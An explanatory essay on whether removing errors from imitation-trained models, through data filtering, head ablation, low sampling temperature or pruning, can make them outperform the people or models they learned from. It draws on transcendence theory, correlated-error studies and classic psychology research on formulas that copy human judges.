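# Can removing a model's flaws raise it above its training data?

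## What counts as removal, and what it would mean to exceed the training data

Much of today's AI begins as imitation. Developers gather records of what people did, such as sentences they wrote, chess moves they played, diagnoses they entered, and motions they guided a robot arm through. A program then learns to predict what the person did next from what came before. The records contain mistakes as well as skill, and the program learns both. One remedy is to remove the mistakes, either before or after training. How good can an imitator become this way, and can it become better than the people it copied?

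### How good and bad habits arrive together

In a large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, most of the imitation happens in *pretraining*. The model receives the opening of a document and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the fragment that actually came next slightly more probable. Predicting text well is demanding. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28 well, for example, a model needs the procedure for long multiplication (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026, *The Persona Selection Model*).

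The model must also predict people's mistakes. If the document is a child's worksheet, a good predictor gives some probability to the right answer, 9,716, and some to the answers children get when they forget to carry. The training score gives the same credit for predicting an error as for predicting a truth. A pretrained model therefore holds a mixture of what many writers would have put, weighted towards the writers the context suggests. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn against thinking of such a model as a copy of a person, because it is trained to match a whole group of people with separate skills and biases.

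After pretraining, developers use *post-training* to reinforce helpful and accurate answers and discourage inaccurate or harmful ones. This makes some of the patterns learned in pretraining more common and others rarer, but many of them remain. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) raises the worry that the finished assistant is a patchwork of fragments from many speakers, including values nobody intended it to have.

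Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied whether language models' cognitive biases come from pretraining or post-training. For example, people tend to prefer a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate", though the two are equivalent, and language models can show the same preference. The researchers took two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and trained each separately on its own post-training data and on the other's. They scored all four combinations on 32 such biases. Models that shared their pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared their post-training data.

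These models are small by current standards, so the result may not fully apply to larger ones. Still, it shows that a flaw can be hidden. On one measure of belief bias (letting prior beliefs sway a judgment about an argument's logic), T5 scored −0.03 after pretraining, almost no bias on a scale from −1 to 1, and 0.50 after post-training. The survival-rate mistake is also a *shared error* because most people err in the same direction, so averaging over more of them does not cancel it.

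### Three ways to exceed the data

"Better than its training data" can mean three different things. Call the people or programs that a model learned from its *sources*.

The weakest claim is that a model is *above the average source*. This would be true of a chess model that learns from players rated between 1000 and 1500, with an average of 1250, and plays at 1350. Some of those players would still beat it regularly. It would also be true of a model that finds the right disease in 76% of cases after training on the notes of fifty doctors who average 70%, the best of whom reaches 85%.

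A model is *above the best source* if it outscores every individual it learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) call this level *transcendence*, also the title of their paper, and define it as an average reward higher than the best single expert's. Their chess model, trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, reached a rating of about 1500. A medical model would meet the definition if it found the right disease in 88% of cases and the best doctor it learned from managed 85%. A model can do this without beating any expert in that expert's own specialty. If it answers heart questions like a cardiologist and skin questions like a dermatologist, it will outscore both on a mixed exam, even though everything it knows was already known to one of them.

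A model is *beyond all sources combined* when it does something that the sources could not have done however they voted, divided the work or combined their knowledge. In chess, this would mean finding a plan that the players in the data would not have found even by conferring. In medicine, it would mean recognizing a sign of disease in a scan that the doctors in the records could not have recognized, even together. This level is hard to measure because nobody can bring the sources together to see what they could do. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on how AI might pass human level, sets a comparable bar for superintelligence, which must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem.

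In one borderline case, Abreu and colleagues imagine a cryptographer and a lawyer working out together whether an embargo on an algorithm is legal. A model that reaches their joint answer has outperformed each of them alone, but the pair could have reached it too, so the model counts only as above the best source. Zhang and colleagues limit their own result in the same way, writing that removing errors is no evidence that a model can produce solutions a human expert could not devise.

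### A worked example

A *subtractive edit* only removes, suppresses or penalises something a model already does or contains. An *additive change* supplies something the model lacked, such as new data, rewarded experience, search or tools. In the earlier example of 347 × 28, a model might assign a probability of 0.4 to the right answer, 9,716, and probabilities of 0.35 and 0.25 to two wrong ones, 9,616 and 9,706. Removing 9,616 leaves a total of 0.65, and rescaling that to 1 raises the right answer's probability to 0.4/0.65, or about 0.62. Removing 9,706 as well raises it to 1, though neither removal teaches the model any arithmetic.

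But the whole gain came from *selection information*, meaning the labels, scores or judgments that decide what to remove. Deleting one of the three answers at random would leave the right answer at 0.62, 0.53 or zero with equal chances, an average of 0.38, which is slightly worse than doing nothing. Here a pocket calculator would provide the selection information. Every claim about removal raises the question of who or what identified the bad part.

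*Temperature*, a setting for sampling from a model, offers a way to select without a calculator. It usually works by raising each probability to the power of one over the temperature and then rescaling. At temperature 1 nothing changes. At 0.5 the right answer rises from 0.4 to 0.46, at 0.1 it rises to 0.79, and near zero the model gives its likeliest answer almost every time. This selection relies on the model's own ranking, which reflects how often the sources gave each answer, so it works when the most common answer is right. If the slip instead has 0.4 and the right answer 0.35, a low temperature drives the right answer towards zero. The person with the calculator can still strike out the slip and raise the right answer to 0.58.

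If the right answer, 9,716, starts with a probability of zero, deleting wrong answers can't produce it, because rescaling zero gives zero. Language models rarely assign exactly zero, because their final computation gives almost every string of text at least a tiny probability. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) therefore uses "accessible support", the set of behaviours a model can practically produce within a finite budget of sampling and search. An answer with a one-in-a-million chance lies outside most budgets, and deleting a wrong answer with a probability of 0.35 raises that chance only to about 1.5 in a million. Deleting every other answer would leave only the right one, but anyone able to do that must already know the right answer, and would be using deletion to put it into the model.

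Long outputs complicate this. If a solution takes twenty independent steps and each is right with probability 0.4, the whole solution is right about once in 90 million attempts. At 0.62 per step, it is right about once in 14,000. Suppressing common errors at each step can therefore make it feasible to generate a complete solution that no source ever produced, even though each step was one that some source could produce.

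### Where an edit can act

An edit can act at five points between the raw records and the finished answer.

| Place | Subtractive edit | Additive change |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Drop games that contain blunders, then train | Add games by stronger players |
| Weights | Set parts of the network to zero | Train further on new examples |
| Activations | Subtract a direction linked to flattery | Add a direction fitted to new examples |
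| Output probabilities | Lower the temperature or bar certain answers | Let a calculator or search program propose answers |
| Training penalties | Penalise the model's own mistakes | Reward successes in an environment that returns new facts |

Weights stay fixed once training ends, while *activations* are the numbers the network computes from each input. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each layer contains many *attention heads*, which move information between positions in the text, such as from a name to a later pronoun. *Ablation* means switching off a part of the network, such as an attention head, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average.

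Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, found small sets of heads whose removal improves a model on a given task without further training. Whether a part is bad can depend on the task. In their simplified model of two conflicting tasks, removing certain heads helped one and hurt the other, even though training had found the best joint solution.

A *steering vector* is a direction in a model's activations, a pattern of increases and decreases that goes with some trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions extracted from a model before post-training still steer the finished version. Subtracting a flattery direction and adding its opposite are the same arithmetic, so a direction's origin is a better guide than its sign to whether steering removes something or adds it. A direction that researchers extract from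 the model's own activations mostly strengthens or weakens things the model already does, whereas one they fit to new examples may add something new.

Penalising wrong answers is similarly hard to separate from rewarding right ones. Li and Liu analyse the common form of reinforcement learning that rewards good answers while holding the model near its starting point. Its ideal solution gives each answer *y* a probability proportional to p₀(*y*) × exp(R(*y*)/β), where p₀ is the original probability, R the reward and β the strength of the hold. Adding the same constant to every reward cancels out when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, so giving a point for each right answer has the same result as taking one off for each wrong answer. In the multiplication example, a penalty of size β on 9,616 alone raises the probability of the right answer to 0.51, and an infinite penalty is equivalent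 to deleting 9,616. An answer whose original probability is zero stays at zero. On Li and Liu's account, a model gains new ability when search, tools or interaction lead it to attempts it could not practically have reached before.

A filter based on outcomes is the hardest case to classify. For example, a hospital might delete from its training records every diagnosis that a later biopsy contradicted. Formally, this only removes data, but the choice of which diagnoses to keep gives the model some information from the biopsies that the doctors didn't have when they wrote their notes. If the model then outperforms the best doctor, some of its advantage comes from that information.

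Selection information can also come from a judge trained on human preferences or from a program such as a unit test. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, uses this distinction to classify post-training methods. Selection information can even come without human labels, and *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that this approach matched or exceeded human supervision on a variety of tasks.

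Researchers often use a benchmark score to choose what to remove. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that removing attention heads cut the reproduction of memorised text by 44–94% across three models, while general text prediction held steady or improved. But the text-prediction scores came from the same benchmark used to choose the heads. An edit chosen for its score on a benchmark will tend to look good on that benchmark, so convincing evidence has to come from a *held-out test*, which uses examples that played no part in the choice.

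### Two expectations

Many researchers expect that much of a model's ability is already present but obscured. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a model that matched o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, after supervised training on just 1,000 examples. The paper argues that the most natural explanation is that the reasoning ability was already in the pretrained weights.

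That is plausible, but the small number does not prove it. Li and Liu note that training examples can come from search, tools or a stronger model, and may therefore contain what the learner lacked. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) add that a hidden ability and an absent one can look identical before training, and that a single example can sometimes remove much of the uncertainty about a rule. They propose measuring what training adds by the number of bits needed to encode the right answers using the model's predictions. A right answer to which the model gives a probability of 0.4 takes 1.3 bits, one at 0.62 takes 0.7, and one at one in a million takes about 20. For each training example, they calculate how many more bits the model needs while learning than the finished model needs on a new example, then add up the differences.

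The opposing view is that imitation has a limit that only new information can raise. Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton wrote that in fields such as mathematics and coding "the knowledge extracted from human data is rapidly approaching a limit", as Crouse reported in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* (2025). Investors have backed the idea. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, describes Silver's $5 billion startup, which aims to build superintelligence using the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems.

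*From AGI to ASI* offers a thought experiment on the same side, in which a modern model is trained on as much text as today, but only on science from before Newton. The report finds it highly improbable that such a model would reason its way to general relativity without calculus or universal gravitation to build on. It treats this "abstraction barrier" as an open question, and suggests that large collectives of models or learning by interaction might overcome it. The argument concerns only what lies beyond all sources combined, so it gives no reason to doubt that the same model, with its errors suppressed, could predict eclipses better than any single astronomer it had read.

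The two expectations can both be true. *Continually self-improving AI* accepts both, saying that the reasoning was latent and that no amount of post-training can bring out an ability the model didn't gain in pretraining. The dispute is then about how high a limit pretraining sets, and whether removing flaws alone can make a model better than its best source or only better than its average one.

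## What theory allows removal to do

To prove when transcendence can happen, Zhang and colleagues set up a small mathematical model. It has questions *x*, possible answers *y* and *k* experts, and expert *i* gives answer *y* to question *x* with probability fᵢ(*y*|*x*). For each training example, a question comes up at random and one expert, drawn with equal chances, answers it. A reward r(*x*, *y*) scores each answer, for example 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and an expert's quality is the average reward over a set of test questions. The learner sees unlimited data and can represent any function at all, so it ends up with exactly the average of the experts' probabilities:

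f̄(*y*|*x*) = (f₁(*y*|*x*) + … + f_k(*y*|*x*)) / *k*

No real model enjoys such generous terms. If even this learner can't do something, better training of the same kind won't help.

### A perfect imitator is only average

Proposition 1 is that this learner never beats its best expert. Drawing an answer from the average distribution is the same as picking an expert at random and letting that expert answer. The learner's score is therefore the mean of the experts' scores, which can't exceed the highest of them.

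The proof shows that a perfect imitator scores exactly the average of its sources, which is a stronger result than the proposition states. If fifty doctors average 70%, a perfect imitator of them also scores 70%. Any improvement has to come from changing the distribution after the model has learned it, or from breaking one of the proof's assumptions.

### Taking the likeliest answer

Lowering the temperature changes the distribution. By Proposition 2, the model beats the best expert at every temperature below some threshold if and only if it would do so by always giving its most likely answer. This is because the model's score approaches the score of that strategy as the temperature falls towards zero. (The paper's temperature formula differs slightly from the usual one, but both have the same limit.) Zhang and colleagues describe choosing the most likely answer as a majority vote among the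 experts, but it is strictly a plurality vote, because the right answer only has to be more popular than any single wrong one.

Suppose three pupils answer 347 × 28. Each gives the right answer, 9,716, with probability 0.4 and otherwise always makes the same mistake, which is 9,616 for the first pupil, 9,706 for the second and 8,716 for the third. The average distribution puts 0.4 on the right answer and 0.2 on each mistake. A model that samples from it is right 40% of the time, like the pupils, while a model that gives the most likely answer is always right. With *n* pupils of accuracy *a* who all make different mistakes, the right answer is the most likely whenever *a* is greater than 1/(*n* + 1). Three pupils need to be right just over 25% of the time, and ninety-nine pupils just over 1%. The model can therefore be more accurate than the best pupil, but not than all the pupils combined,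 since they could have found the same answer by voting.

A model can outperform even a single expert who is its only source, provided that the expert's mistakes are scattered. Proposition 3 concerns an expert who knows the right answer but, with some probability ρ, picks at random from all the options. With four options and ρ = 0.8, the expert gives the right answer with probability 0.2 + 0.8/4 = 0.4 and each wrong answer with probability 0.2. These are the same numbers as for the three pupils, and a low temperature again recovers the right answer every time.

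Proposition 4 covers specialists who are always right in one subject and guess evenly in the rest. With ten specialists, one per subject, and four options per question, the right answer has an average probability of 0.1 + 0.9/4 = 0.325, and each wrong answer has 0.225. On an exam divided evenly among the ten subjects, each specialist scores 32.5%, while always choosing the most likely answer scores 100%. The test must include at least two subjects, because a specialist tested only on their own subject would already score 100%.

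The assumption of unlimited data matters here because the right answer's lead over each wrong answer is only 1/*k*. With 1,000 specialists, the right answer has a probability of 0.25075 and each wrong answer has 0.24975. Telling these apart with reasonable confidence would take about two million recorded answers to the same question.

### When the sources share an error

If all three pupils instead make the same mistake, each answers 9,616 with probability 0.6 and correctly with probability 0.4, and so does a model that learns their average. Lowering the temperature until the model always gives its most likely answer, 9,616, reduces its accuracy from 40% to zero, below that of every pupil it learned from.

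Between these extremes, the most common answer switches abruptly from right to wrong. If a fraction *s* of the pupils' errors are the same mistake and the rest scatter widely, the right answer is the most common as long as 0.6 × *s* is less than 0.4, which means *s* is below two-thirds. Over a whole exam, a model that always gives the most likely answer is correct on the questions where the right answer is the most common, so it beats these pupils only if those make up more than 40% of the exam.

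In practice, errors often coincide. Abreu and colleagues remark that people outside a field tend to share misconceptions about it, so their errors are usually correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. In a separate comparison of 349 models from a leaderboard, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Voting may therefore correct fewer errors when the sources are more accurate.

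*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) put 305 multiple-choice questions to a vote among 15 models. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote scored 84.3%, well above the models' average of about 75% but below the best model's 90.5%. Each model ran at temperature zero, so a perfect imitator of all 15 that always gave the most likely answer would also score 84.3%.

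At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues take this as a sign that the group "knows" the answers and that voting fails to recover them. This is weak evidence of knowledge, because if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

Voting may work better with human sources than with models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three leading language models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range among human forecasters. If that difference holds more widely, a model trained on other models' output has less to gain from a low temperature than one trained on human output. But even when the average correlation is low, nearly everyone may make the same mistake on some questions,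 as in the survival-rate example, and voting makes the answers to those questions worse.

### When sources write mostly about what they know

Proposition 1 also relies on equal weighting, with every expert equally likely to answer every question. Real records are different, since cardiologists write most of the notes about hearts. Abreu and colleagues drop this assumption. They write g(a|*x*) for the probability that an example of question *x* comes from expert a, and r_x(f_a) for that expert's expected reward on the question. Their Theorem 2.1 is that a model imitating two experts, a and b, with no change of temperature, can beat both only if

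E[(r_x(f_a) − r_x(f_b)) × (g(a|*x*) − g(b|*x*))] > 0

where E is the average over test questions. Put simply, whichever expert is better at a question must tend to write more about it. The proof takes two steps. The model's lead over a is the average of g(b|*x*) times b's lead over a, and its lead over b is the average of g(a|*x*) times a's lead over b. Both must be positive, and adding them gives the expression above.

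For example, suppose a cardiologist is right about 90% of heart cases and 50% of skin cases, and a dermatologist has the reverse record. On an even mixture of cases, each scores 70%. If each writes 80% of the notes in their own field, a perfect imitator scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%, which beats both doctors without removing any flaws. The imitator scores 70% if they write equally about both fields, and 58% if each writes 80% of the notes in the other's field. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the cardiologist were better at both subjects, the expression could still be positive, but no mixture of the two doctors could beat the cardiologist.

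Unequal weights can also correct an error that most voters share. If nine general practitioners mistake a certain skin cancer for a harmless mole and one dermatologist does not, the mistake gets 90% of the vote under equal weights. But if the dermatologist writes 60% of the notes on such cases, the most likely answer is correct.

On the open web, though, a claim's weight depends on how much people write and how often others copy them, and neither is tied to accuracy. A myth repeated on ten thousand pages is counted ten thousand times. Deleting copied pages before training only removes data and leaves at least one copy of every claim, but it can still change which answer has the most weight.

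### Questions nobody has answered

The propositions also assume that test questions resemble those in the training data. But almost every chess position after about move 15 is new, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so no group of players has voted on it. A model can approximate a vote only by treating similar positions as the same, and the propositions don't establish when it will group them correctly. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that extending their theory to reasoning would mean giving up the assumption that test questions resemble the training data.

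Language adds another difficulty, because the same answer can be worded in several ways. A model might give "melanoma" a probability of 0.2, "malignant melanoma" 0.2 and "eczema" 0.3. The right diagnosis then has a total probability of 0.4, but the most likely single string is "eczema".

Abreu and colleagues offer a different argument, based on simplicity, for questions that combine two experts' knowledge. Suppose one expert knows where a poet was born and another knows who governs that town, and the question is who governs the poet's birthplace. A learner could memorise every such two-step answer in its training data, or it could store the single facts and chain them. If the learner tends towards the smaller store, it will switch to chaining once the two-step examples outnumber the single facts by more than a fixed amount, which accounts for the space the chaining procedure takes up. It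 can then answer questions that neither expert could answer alone. This gain comes from how the learner generalises, so removal plays no part in it.

### Text can hold more than its writers could do

So far the records have held only the experts' own answers. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting internet text can take more ability than the people who wrote it had. He imagines an online list where each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. Whoever wrote the line "8,633, 89, 97" only had to multiply, but a model reading from left to right has to factor 8,633 to predict 89. Yudkowsky grants that models won't manage this for large primes, but any progress they make still improves their training score.

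More ordinary text also records things its writers could not have worked out. A scientific paper reports the results of an experiment, and a news story reports events that perhaps nobody could have predicted the day before. In the terms of Proposition 1, the world itself is then one of the experts. A hospital record might contain a doctor's impression, "probably benign", followed a week later by a laboratory report of cancer. A model that learned to predict the laboratory reports from the earlier notes could outperform every doctor in the data without contradicting the proposition. Suppressing the model's imitation of the doctors' impressions would then be a subtractive edit with a large effect.

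Yudkowsky also distinguishes making an error from predicting one. An actress who can predict someone's mistakes and act them out on stage need not be equally prone to them. Similarly, a model that predicts when a child will forget to carry may have learned both the correct procedure and the slip. If so, removing the slip would leave the correct procedure. But the model may have learned only that the wrong answer 9,616 often follows 347 × 28. The argument shows that this kind of hidden ability is possible, not that a given model has it.

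The essay then calls the training task "harder than being an actual human", which commenters disputed. Some accepted that the training score keeps rewarding improvement beyond human level, but objected to comparing the demands of a task with the ability of a person. The ability needed for a perfect score is little guide to what a particular system will achieve. One reply defending Yudkowsky was that almost any task, including chess and calculating the digits of pi, can be done better than humans do it. That makes the claim more plausible but less informative. Training a model to imitate human text doesn't limit it to human ability, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will come close to the highest ability the training score would reward.

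### Carving a capable network out of a random one

The edits so far all begin with something that has learned from its sources, but a more extreme test of removal begins with a network that has learned nothing. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) gave an image-recognition network, a Wide ResNet-50, 69 million random weights. They never changed any of the weights and only deleted connections, keeping 30%. The remaining network named the right object in 73.3% of test photographs from ImageNet, a standard benchmark. A ResNet-34, which has about as many weights as they kept, scored the same after ordinary training, and a fully trained Wide ResNet-50 scored 78.1%. The 73.3% came from random weights that all had the same size within a layer and differed only in sign, while weights drawn from a bell curve gave 68.0%.

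The intuition is that a large network contains very many smaller ones. If each of its *S* subnetworks has a tiny probability *q* of being good enough, the chance that none is good enough is roughly (1 − *q*)^*S*, which shrinks towards zero as the network grows.

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues turned this intuition into a theorem in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020). For any target network with weights of limited size, a random network that is twice as deep and sufficiently wide will, with high probability, contain a subnetwork whose output matches the target's to any chosen accuracy. Suppose the target has a weight of 0.37. A random weight between −1 and 1 has a 1% chance of falling within 0.01 of that value, so 500 random weights have a 99.3% chance of including at least one that does. Pruning keeps that weight and deletes the rest. The full proof needs two random layers for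 every target layer, partly because the network's units block negative signals, so positive and negative inputs need separate paths. The number of weights in the subnetwork is within a constant factor of the number in the target.

In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) extended the result to language by pruning a random transformer for translation. They made each layer by deleting different weights from the same random set. With a pretrained embedding layer, which turns words into numbers, the pruned model reached 98% and 92% of the scores of trained transformers on two translation benchmarks. Without the pretrained embedding layer, its scores on the standard BLEU scale fell from 34.1 to 29.5 and from 25.2 to 17.3.

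Removal itself therefore does not limit what a network can do. In principle, deleting the right weights from a large enough random network can produce any ability that a trained network of limited size could have. But Ramanujan and colleagues needed a great many labelled photographs to find the right weights. Their method gives every connection a score and runs the network with only the top-scoring 30% in each layer. It then uses the error on labelled images to adjust the scores by gradient descent, the standard procedure for training weights. This is effectively training, with what the network learns stored in the pattern of deletions. Malach and colleagues show that finding the best pattern is computationally hard in general, so removal is not an easy way to avoid training.

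### Counting the information in a removal

Information theory can measure how much information a choice of deletions could carry. Identifying one of *N* equally likely options takes log₂ *N* bits, which is the number of yes-or-no questions needed. This puts very different edits on the same scale.

| Subtractive edit | Most information the choice can carry |
|---|---|
| Pick one of 16 temperature settings | 4 bits |
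| Switch off up to 3 of 672 attention heads | 26 bits |
| Drop the wrong 30% of 100,000 diagnoses | 88,000 bits |
| Keep 30% of 69 million random weights | 61 million bits |

The attention-head figure fits the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, who switched off at most three heads in models with up to 672. There are about 50 million ways to do that in the largest model, so specifying one takes about 26 bits. The answer to a four-option question takes two bits, so 26 bits could hold the answers to about thirteen questions. If such an edit improves a model's score across a thousand new questions, almost all of the ability it reveals must already have been in the weights.

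The pruned random network is the opposite case. A computer can regenerate its random weights from a short starting number, so everything the network has learned about photographs is in the pattern of deletions, which would fill a file of about 7.6 megabytes. The filtered diagnoses fall between these two cases. Each decision to keep or drop a note can provide up to 0.88 bits of information about whether the doctor was right, which adds up to a substantial amount across a large hospital.

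These figures are maximums, because a pattern of deletions chosen by coin flips takes just as many bits to write down but contains no information about photographs. The amount of information the pattern contains about the data is their *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In *No Free Prune*, Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024) define a network's effective parameter count as the number of remaining weights plus the mutual information between the deletions and the training data. Two networks with the same number of weights can then differ in capacity because the deletions in one depended on the data.

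Kumar and colleagues prove that a network needs a high effective parameter count to fit noisy data closely while still responding smoothly to small changes in its input. They conjecture that deletions chosen during or after training carry much more information than those chosen before it, and their experiments on neural networks support this. This would explain why engineers can delete a large share of a network's weights after training with little loss in performance, while the most popular methods for choosing deletions before training barely outperform random deletion.

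## Studies of human judges: models that beat the people they copy

In the 1960s, psychologists began fitting simple formulas to the decisions of clinicians, managers and admissions committees, then checking whether the person or the formula predicted outcomes better. The formula often predicted better, although it was fitted only to the person's decisions, not to the outcomes. Psychologists call this method *bootstrapping*, a word that statisticians use for something else. Zhang and colleagues' third proposition describes a similar case, where a model outperforms the single expert it copied because the expert's mistakes are scattered.

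### Goldberg's 29 psychologists

Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970) is the best-known test. It used the records of 861 patients with a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, from seven American hospitals and clinics. Each patient had 11 scores from the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists saw only these scores and rated each patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

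Goldberg then used linear regression to build a formula for each psychologist. The formula multiplies each of the 11 scores by a weight and adds the results, and the regression finds the weights that best reproduce that psychologist's ratings. Goldberg used the diagnoses only afterwards, to measure accuracy as a correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

The psychologists averaged 0.28 and their formulas averaged 0.31. Twenty-five of the 29 formulas beat the psychologist they copied, and the other four scored lower by 0.01 or less. The result also held on new patients. Formulas built from half of the patients beat the psychologists on the other half in 86% of comparisons, and formulas built from a tenth of the patients did so in 72%.

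Goldberg's explanation is that a clinician "has his days". Boredom, tiredness, illness and distraction lead people to give different answers to identical cases, and these fluctuations can only make them less accurate. A formula always gives the same answer for the same scores, so it keeps the psychologist's usual weights and drops the fluctuations. Copying with a formula is therefore a subtractive edit. It needs no outcomes as selection information, relying instead on the assumption that whatever doesn't fit a weighted sum is noise.

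The gain was small. A typical formula scored higher than the average psychologist but well below the best one, who scored 0.39. The best formula reached 0.43, but it copied a psychologist who scored only 0.36, and Goldberg found no reliable way to pick out that psychologist without knowing the diagnoses. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists gave 0.35, better than the typical formula. A regression fitted to the diagnoses, which gives the best possible weighted sum, reached 0.46. Copying closed only 0.03 of the 0.18 gap between the typical psychologist and that regression.

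### The lens model equation

The *lens model equation* describes when copying helps. Its name comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who pictured people as viewing the world through a lens of imperfect clues. The equation compares two weighted sums of the same clues, one fitted to the judge's ratings and the other to the outcomes:

r = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

- r is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the ratings and the outcomes.
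- Re is the correlation between the outcome formula's predictions and the outcomes. It measures how well any weighted sum of the clues can predict what happens.
- Rs is the correlation between the judge formula's predictions and the judge's actual ratings. It measures how closely the judge sticks to a weighted sum.
- G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It measures how good the judge's weights are.
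- C is the correlation between what the two formulas miss. It is positive if the judge tends to rate patients as more psychotic than the judge's own formula would when they really are more likely to be psychotic than the outcome formula predicts.

A positive C means that the judge knows something the weighted sums leave out. This could be an informative combination of scores or a fact the researchers did not record.

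The formula that copies the judge always applies the same weights, so its Rs is 1, the second term disappears, and its accuracy is G × Re. Suppose G is 0.9, Re is 0.7, the judge's Rs is 0.8 and C is 0. The judge's accuracy is then 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504, the copy's is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and that of a formula fitted to outcomes is 0.70. Copying removes the judge's inconsistency, but correcting the judge's weights requires information about outcomes.

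If some of the judge's departures from the formula reflect insight, copying still gains G × Re × (1 − Rs), or 0.126, from consistency, but it loses the whole second term, which is C × 0.714 × 0.6, or about 0.43 × C. The gain and loss are equal when C is about 0.29. Above that level, copying loses more accuracy by discarding insight than it gains from consistency. If C is 0.5, the judge scores 0.72 and beats even the formula fitted to outcomes.

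Goldberg's data contain examples on both sides of this line. For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Re 0.46, Rs 0.77 and C 0.08. At these values copying helps as long as C is below about 0.13, so the typical psychologist's model did better than the psychologist. Averaging the 29 psychologists' ratings cancelled much of their individual noise, which raised Rs to 0.89 and C to 0.13. For these averaged ratings, copying would have helped only if C were below about 0.09, and a formula fitted to them scored 0.33, slightly worse than the ratings' own 0.35. Once averaging has removed most of the noise, fitting a formula can remove knowledge that the group shares.

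### What the formula keeps from the judge

Robyn Dawes, a psychologist who worked with Goldberg's data, had found the same effect in graduate admissions. His 1971 study covered 111 psychology students at the University of Oregon, whose performance the faculty later rated. The admissions committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings, while a formula that copied the committee reached 0.25. College grades alone reached 0.21, according to a summary by the investment firm Alpha Architect (2013).

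The committee's figure comes from only 23 students, because its rating scale had changed from year to year. With so few students, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 0.06. The comparison also leaves out everyone the committee rejected, so its ratings may have been more informative across all applicants than they appear here.

Dawes's 1971 paper attributes the effect to people applying valid principles poorly. A formula extracts the principles, provided that the person's lapses are unrelated to the information in the file. A committee's lapses when tired meet this condition, but if the committee always gives too much weight to a famous college, its formula will too.

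In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes asked how much of a formula's success comes from the judge. He and Bernard Corrigan had built 10,000 formulas with random weights for each of five prediction tasks. They fixed only the direction of each weight, so that better grades, for example, always counted in an applicant's favour. They also tried giving every clue the same weight. The table shows average correlations with the true outcomes.

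| Task | Judges | Copies of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
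| Values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

The copies beat the judges in all five tasks. But random weights did about as well as the copies or better in four of the tasks, and equal weights beat the copies in all five. Weighted sums of the same clues tend to give similar answers when their weights have the same signs. For two uncorrelated clues X and Y with equal variance, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.8. Even in the ellipse task, where the true value came from multiplying features in pairs, adding the features up gave a correlation of 0.97 with the true value.

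The judges' exact weights therefore added little. Dawes concluded that people are good at knowing what to look for and bad at combining the information. Much of the gain came from the form of the formula, which the researchers chose and which happened to suit these tasks, so the gain is weaker evidence that copying judges filters out their errors.

Whether a formula beats the person it copies can also depend on the formula's form. In a study by Robert Libby, 43 loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right 74% of the time, and the formulas fitted to their judgments were right 72% of the time. Dawes knew of no other published exception to the usual result that the formulas do better. Goldberg then rescaled some skewed financial ratios before fitting the formulas, and 72% of the formulas beat their officers. Predictions based only on the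 ratio of assets to liabilities were right 80% of the time.

In Hillel Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, recorded what they saw, and rated the overall severity of each case. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived. But the features they recorded did predict survival when weighted by a regression fitted to the survival times. The doctors could see the relevant signs but didn't know what they implied about survival, so a model trained to copy their overall ratings would have weighted those signs poorly too.

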